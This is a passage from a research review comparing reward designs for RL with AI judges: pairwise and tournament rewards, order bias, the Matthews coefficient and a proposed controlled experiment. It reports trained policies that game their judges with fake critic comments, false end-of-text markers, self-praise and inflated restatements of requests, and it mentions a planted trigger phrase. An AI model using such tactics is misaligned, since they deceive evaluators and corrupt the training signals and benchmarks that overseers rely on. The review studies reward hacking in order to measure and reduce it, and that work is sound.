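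The results also show that a few runs can be misleading. Win rates of runs with the same reward typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. Swap-Pair led listwise judging by 1.1 points over the first three seeds but by 11.4 over all 16. Most other training comparisons of ranks and pairwise judges used a single run per method, so differences of a few points there could easily be due to chance.

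Swap-Pair takes 81 seconds per step, compared with 44 for listwise judging. But 200 steps with Swap-Pair (4.5 GPU-hours) gave a win rate 8.5 points higher than 600 steps with listwise judging (7.3 GPU-hours).

### Human preferences and longer training

Five raters compared images from the trained models on 300 new prompts. They preferred the Swap-Pair model to the starting model in 62.0% of judgements, counting ties as half. They preferred it to the listwise model in 58.6%, to the one-order model in 54.6% and to the model trained on votes in 53.1%. The interval for that last figure, 49.4% to 56.9%, includes an even split. The raters did not see images from the model trained on separate ratings from the same judge, so the 10.2-point lead over that method is based only on automatic scores.

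Human evaluation ranked these methods in the same order as HPSv2.1 did, which supports using HPSv2.1 to compare rewards that were not trained on it. But HPSv2.1 was a poor guide to human preference for a model trained directly on its scores. That model had an HPSv2.1 win rate of 83.6%, compared with 66.4% for the Swap-Pair model, yet people preferred the Swap-Pair model's images in 58.1% of judgements between the two.

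Chang and colleagues looked for signs of exploitation in the 600-step runs. Average colour saturation stayed within 2% of the starting model's for every reward. Diversity fell by about 5% with both listwise judging and Swap-Pair. Scores on ImageReward and the prompt-matching test GenEval rose along with the HPSv2.1 win rate at every checkpoint.

Listwise judging showed no clear exploitation either, so Swap-Pair's lead is not evidence that it prevents exploitation. A more accurate signal could produce the same lead by helping the policy learn faster. The runs also used a KL penalty weight of 0.4, ten times that of the public configuration they were based on. A penalty this large would make exploitation harder with any reward.

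A larger test used the public weight of 0.04 and thirty times as many training images as the 600-step runs. Swap-Pair reached a win rate of 79.1%, compared with 73.9% for Pref-GRPO's reward and 72.4% for averaged listwise judging. Swap-Pair's GenEval score rose from 67.0 before training to 72.3, so training had not raised the reward at the expense of prompt accuracy. However, each method had only three runs, and the researchers evaluated each run only at the end, so they could not tell whether quality had peaked earlier.

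### Tournaments instead of every pair

A tournament needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tournaments to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to write research reports. In the simplest version, the trainer shuffles eight reports and pairs them up. A judge picks the better report in each pair, using a rubric written for that question. Each winner gets a point and moves on to the next round, until one report remains. The trainer may repeat the tournament several times, then adds up each report's points and scales them to between 0 and 1.

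One tournament takes seven judge calls, but it gives a coarse ranking. The four reports that lose in the first round all get zero points, the next two get one, the runner-up gets two and the winner gets three. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best report has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting zero. Repeating the tournament with new pairings reduces the effect of luck.

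In the first two result columns below, the training judge scores reports on Deep Research Bench. The third column is from a different judge on the same benchmark, and the last is from a medical benchmark.

| Reward | 600 steps | 1,100 steps | 600 steps, new judge | HealthBench-Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.1 | – | 14.1 | 47.3 |
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 50.4 |
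| Every pair | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 | 51.7 |
| One tournament | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 | 51.3 |
| Two tournaments | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 52.5 |
| Three tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 | 51.6 |
| Four tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 | 51.1 |

Both kinds of comparison did better than overall scores, even under a judge that had not supplied the reward, so the policy probably had not just learned the training judge's preferences. With overall scores, the early improvement disappeared by step 1,100, which looks like overoptimization. But the loss did not occur when Yang and colleagues used a smaller policy or a different training judge, so it may have been one bad run.

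The advantage of tournaments over judging every pair is less certain. Repeating a tournament should make the ranking more reliable, yet the best number of repeats changed from column to column. Each training result comes from a single run, so much of this variation is probably chance. On average, the four tournament settings beat judging every pair by 1.8 points at 600 steps, 0.9 at 1,100 and 5.1 with the new judge, while the medical scores were practically equal. In the image experiment, which had 16 runs per method, three tournaments did slightly worse than judging every pair in one order.

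Using three tournaments reduced the number of calls per question from 28 to 21 (25%) and training time from 89 to 68 hours (about 24%). Training on separate scores took about 11 hours.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

A policy can exploit an error only if some responses benefit from it more than others on average. The analysis by Gao and colleagues implies that, without division by the standard deviation, an error that adds the same amount to every response's expected reward does not affect the direction of training.

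Order bias is mostly harmless in this way if a response's position does not depend on its content. In the image runs that judged each pair in only one order, the image generated first always appeared first. The judge chose the first image in 62.5% of comparisons, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. The policy could not exploit this because it did not control which image came first. The bias still added noise, which may be why these runs fell behind Swap-Pair, although Chang and colleagues do not claim to have shown this.

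Candidate-set sensitivity also looks hard to exploit in the form the audit measured. Adding an image usually changed which of the other images won, so the added image gained nothing. A policy could learn to produce responses that make a judge undervalue the responses they are compared with, but the audit did not test for this.

A preference for length is different because the policy controls how much it writes. When Zarei and colleagues let summaries vary in length, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner, although winners and losers differed by only 13 to 14 words on average. Under a strict length budget, the difference fell to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their advantage when length varied, since they can include more of the article.

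Correcting for order can make a bias toward longer responses easier to exploit. Suppose a judge adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the first response and 0.5 to those of the longer one, while the longer response is worse by 0.2. The longer response has log-odds of 1.3 and wins if it comes first, but has log-odds of −0.7 and loses if it comes second. With one comparison in a random order, it wins half the time, so the policy gains nothing by writing more. Swap-Pair adds the log-odds from both orders to get 0.6, so the longer response wins every time.

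## Tests in which the correct answer is known

Mathematics problems with known answers give the clearest test of whether a transform limits exploitation. The policy trains only on the judge's scores, and researchers measure its accuracy with an answer key withheld from training. A response's length, style and confidence may affect the judge's score, but not whether the answer matches the key. Most experiments on chat and images instead measure quality with a second learned model, which may share the judge's errors.

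Answer keys have smaller problems. The program that looks for the final answer in the text sometimes misses it. Wang checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that the program was wrong in 5.7% of them. A solution can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. But training never uses the key, so the policy gets no reward for exploiting these errors.

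### A pairwise reward on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a pairwise reward in this way, again with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy and the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge compared two solutions and picked one as the better. That solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. The researchers hoped the judge would be harder to fool with an incorrect solution if it also saw a correct one.

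The policy exploited the pairwise reward faster than it exploited a baseline reward from a judge that read one solution at a time. The baseline used seven votes per solution so that both runs had the same total number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues do not consider this baseline easy to improve on, and they also got worse results when they made the policy write numbered steps. The baseline could still be exploited, however. In the main experiments, a policy trained with solutions judged one at a time learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training.

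Kenton and colleagues conclude that pairwise rewards train a policy efficiently towards what the judge prefers, but do not help the judge recognize correct solutions, because its preferences depend on things other than correctness. This matters a lot in mathematics, probably because many pairs contain two right or two wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right and the two in a pair are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. In these 58% of pairs, correctness cannot decide the winner, yet one solution still gets 1 and the other 0. The share is probably higher in practice, because solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A judge that assesses each solution separately can accept both right answers, which gives the policy no reason to prefer the more persuasive one.

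*Pref-GRPO* found the opposite in image generation, where its pairwise judge seemed to reduce exploitation. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in quality, so a forced choice between them is less often arbitrary. The judge was also trained for the task and reasoned before choosing.

### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

The Matthews correlation coefficient, whose decline Kenton and colleagues treat as reward hacking, combines four counts. For verdicts on single solutions, let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

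MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The table shows three invented sets of 100 solutions.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accepted | Verdicts that match the key | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 75% | 81% | 0.53 |
| Late in training | 63 | 2 | 28 | 7 | 91% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Easier problems | 90 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 99% | 91% | 0.30 |

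From the first row to the second, the reward rises from 0.75 to 0.91 while the policy's accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. The coefficient falls by almost half because the judge now accepts 80% of wrong answers instead of 40%. The share of matching verdicts is a poor substitute for the coefficient because it is highest in the third row, where the judge rejects only one wrong answer in ten.

The coefficient is harder to interpret for a pairwise judge, which has to reject one solution even if both are right. Suppose that each chosen solution counts as accepted and that 70% of solutions are right, independently of each other. A judge that always chose the right solution when there was exactly one would have a coefficient of only 0.46, which is the maximum. If 75% of solutions were right, the maximum would drop to 0.43. Pairwise and single-solution runs therefore should not be compared on the level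 of the coefficient, although a rise in the share of right solutions would not alone cause a large fall in it. Counting only pairs with exactly one right solution would remove the problem.

### How far the result extends

The pairwise experiment was preliminary. Kenton and colleagues used the full dataset without separating training and validation problems, so the results do not show how either policy would do on new problems. The comparison is still fair in that respect, because the baseline used the same data. They did not analyse the solutions from the pairwise run in detail, so it is unclear which features the judge preferred.

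The description covers the reward for one pair and does not mention a win rate over a whole response group. Averaging over more opponents would make the reward less noisy, but it would also make any consistent preference of the judge easier to learn. The training algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how it turned rewards into advantages. The experiment used only one judge, which was weaker than the policy it judged, and a stronger one might well have done better.

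In the same study, debate with a critic kept the judge's coefficient stable for much longer than the single-solution baseline did.

### Pairwise rewards against a stronger judge

Other researchers have tested pairwise rewards on open-ended tasks, using a stronger model instead of an answer key. This follows the "gold" model design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used within-group win rates as the reward in GRPO, with groups of eight. They trained two pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B on labels from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. One reasoned before choosing and the other did not. On test pairs, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time and the other judge 90.0%.

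The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge severely exploited that judge, despite the 90% agreement. Liu and colleagues had seen the same pattern with non-reasoning judges that scored responses one at a time, so switching to win rates did not prevent the exploitation.

The policy trained with the reasoning judge did very well according to the gold judge, but it did so by deceiving both judges. Its responses contained false end-of-text markers and repeatedly praised their own quality. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that they already met. This exploits the comparison between responses, because a judge could mark down the competing response for missing those requirements.

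The tactics also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 model at 86.8%. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that scored responses one at a time reached only 39.1% on these prompts, though both policies scored about 90% on creative writing. Arena-Hard compares responses in pairs, so a policy that has learned to manipulate comparisons may have an advantage there. Judge size may also explain some of the difference, because the pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the other had 4 billion.

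These results also show that a gold judge can mislead, because Liu and colleagues would have concluded from its scores alone that the reasoning judge had solved the problem. Their comparison of pairwise judges was small because training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge of single responses.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran longer tests of pairwise judges on creative writing. They trained policies with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two new stories from the current policy and trains on the judge's preference between them. Like GRPO with groups of two, online DPO uses only which response won. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and they discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

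With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before judging, the policy's Elo rating under the gold evaluator peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the step-460 policy about 85% of the time. Training the judge had raised its agreement with the gold labels from 60.0% to 83.2%, yet a policy trained with the original judge was rated higher at step 460, at 542.

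Neither checking both orders nor ignoring the size of the judge's preference prevented this decline. The conclusion is limited because the gold evaluator is itself a Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, and it matches those votes 79% of the time. Raychev and colleagues did not train a policy on separate scores, so their experiment cannot show whether pairwise rewards made overoptimization faster or slower.

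### Bounded and accept-or-reject rewards

Wang's experiments on grade-school mathematics used a sigmoid reward. The judge answers Yes or No to whether a solution is correct. If G is the log-odds of Yes, the reward is

sigmoid(aG + b),

where Wang fitted a and b to samples from the policies before reinforcement learning. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO then standardizes it within groups of eight.

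Bounding the reward did not prevent exploitation. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, the judge's acceptance rate for the smaller policy's held-out answers rose from 62% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the same form of reward, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy ended where it had started.

Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges with a higher AUC before training were exploited less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a fixed sigmoid cannot improve it. But Wang did not train on the raw log-odds, so a sigmoid could still have slowed exploitation.

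Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, discarded even more of the score, keeping only whether a judge accepted or rejected each solution. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the solutions, judged them itself, and was trained with DPO to prefer accepted solutions to rejected ones. On 1,319 test problems, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Extreme scores could not have caused this result, because the reward had only two values.

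Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that the policy could make more convincing. When the policy could reason step by step, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

Changing how the judge worked helped far more than discarding the sizes of the gaps between scores. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This version accepted no wrong answers throughout training when it was used as the reward. The method requires a judge that can solve the problems, and a judge weaker than the policy it scores often can't.

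*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms on a deliberately exploitable reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A stronger model classified 48–53% of the responses as reward hacking after GRPO and 67–68% after RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. The paper attributes GRPO's lower rate to group standardization, which dilutes extreme rewards. But DAPO also standardizes within groups and reached 67% on the smallest model, so standardization cannot be the whole explanation.

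*InfAlign* (2024) tested a transform without training a policy. The transform, called calibration, replaces each score with its percentile among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers planted a phrase such as "Sure" in the preferred responses of the reward model's training data, then moved it to the worse responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones. The reason is unclear, because converting scores to percentiles cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt.

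### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines training on raw and transformed scores from the same judge, comparing the policies at equal KL divergence, and checking them against an answer key after accuracy has peaked. Pronesti and colleagues ran the closest test of ranks, comparing GOPO with GRPO on mathematics, but did not continue the GOPO run to look for a decline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) has a suitable design, with a gold reward model and Dr. GRPO, but its listed baselines include neither PAR nor ranks.

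A direct test would need a frozen judge that reads one solution and outputs the log-odds that it is correct. The first four rewards in the table would all come from that number.

| Run | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Log-odds | Baseline |
| Raw, slower | Log-odds, with a lower learning rate | Effect of slower training alone |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the log-odds minus a reference score | Effect of bounding |
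| Ranks | Evenly spaced ranks, standardized | Effect of discarding gap sizes |
| Pairwise judge | Win rates from the same model reading two solutions in both orders | Effect of changing the judge's task |
| Answer key | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Check that the policy can improve |

The run that uses the answer key as its reward is a control and should come first. In Wang's experiments, the smaller policy did not clearly improve even with this reward, so a judge's reward was unlikely to make accuracy rise and then fall. Competition problems like those of Kenton and colleagues are a better choice, because accuracy on them did follow that pattern under the judge's reward.

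Each judge-trained run should continue until accuracy is well below its peak, with checkpoints at KL divergences of, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats. Wang's policies reached a set level of exploitation between 5 and 16 nats in the two pairings compared, so these checkpoints should cover the decline. Comparing accuracy at equal divergence would show whether a transform only slows training or also changes what the policy learns. The PAR and raw runs also need versions without the division by the standard deviation, which cancels much of the sigmoid's flattening.

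The researchers should also record how often each advantage has the correct sign. In a group with both right and wrong answers, right answers should get positive advantages and wrong answers negative ones. Ono and colleagues argue that exploitation often begins when an error in the reward model makes training reinforce a response it should discourage. Transforms can also change the signs, as win rates did for the second-best response in the earlier five-score example.

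Random variation between runs could hide a real effect. If final accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, eight runs per method give a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference between two methods. A few runs with groups of two would also check the setup. Raw scores, PAR and ranks give the same advantages in groups of that size, so any consistent difference would suggest a mistake in the code.

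A version of this test can be run without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 stored responses per prompt and compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, which weights each response in proportion to the exponential of its score. Researchers could do the same with stored mathematics solutions, using raw scores, sigmoids and percentiles in turn, and measure accuracy at each KL divergence. With 8,192 samples, the divergence cannot exceed about 9 nats. The test would show which solutions each transform favours, but not whether a policy can learn to produce new exploits.
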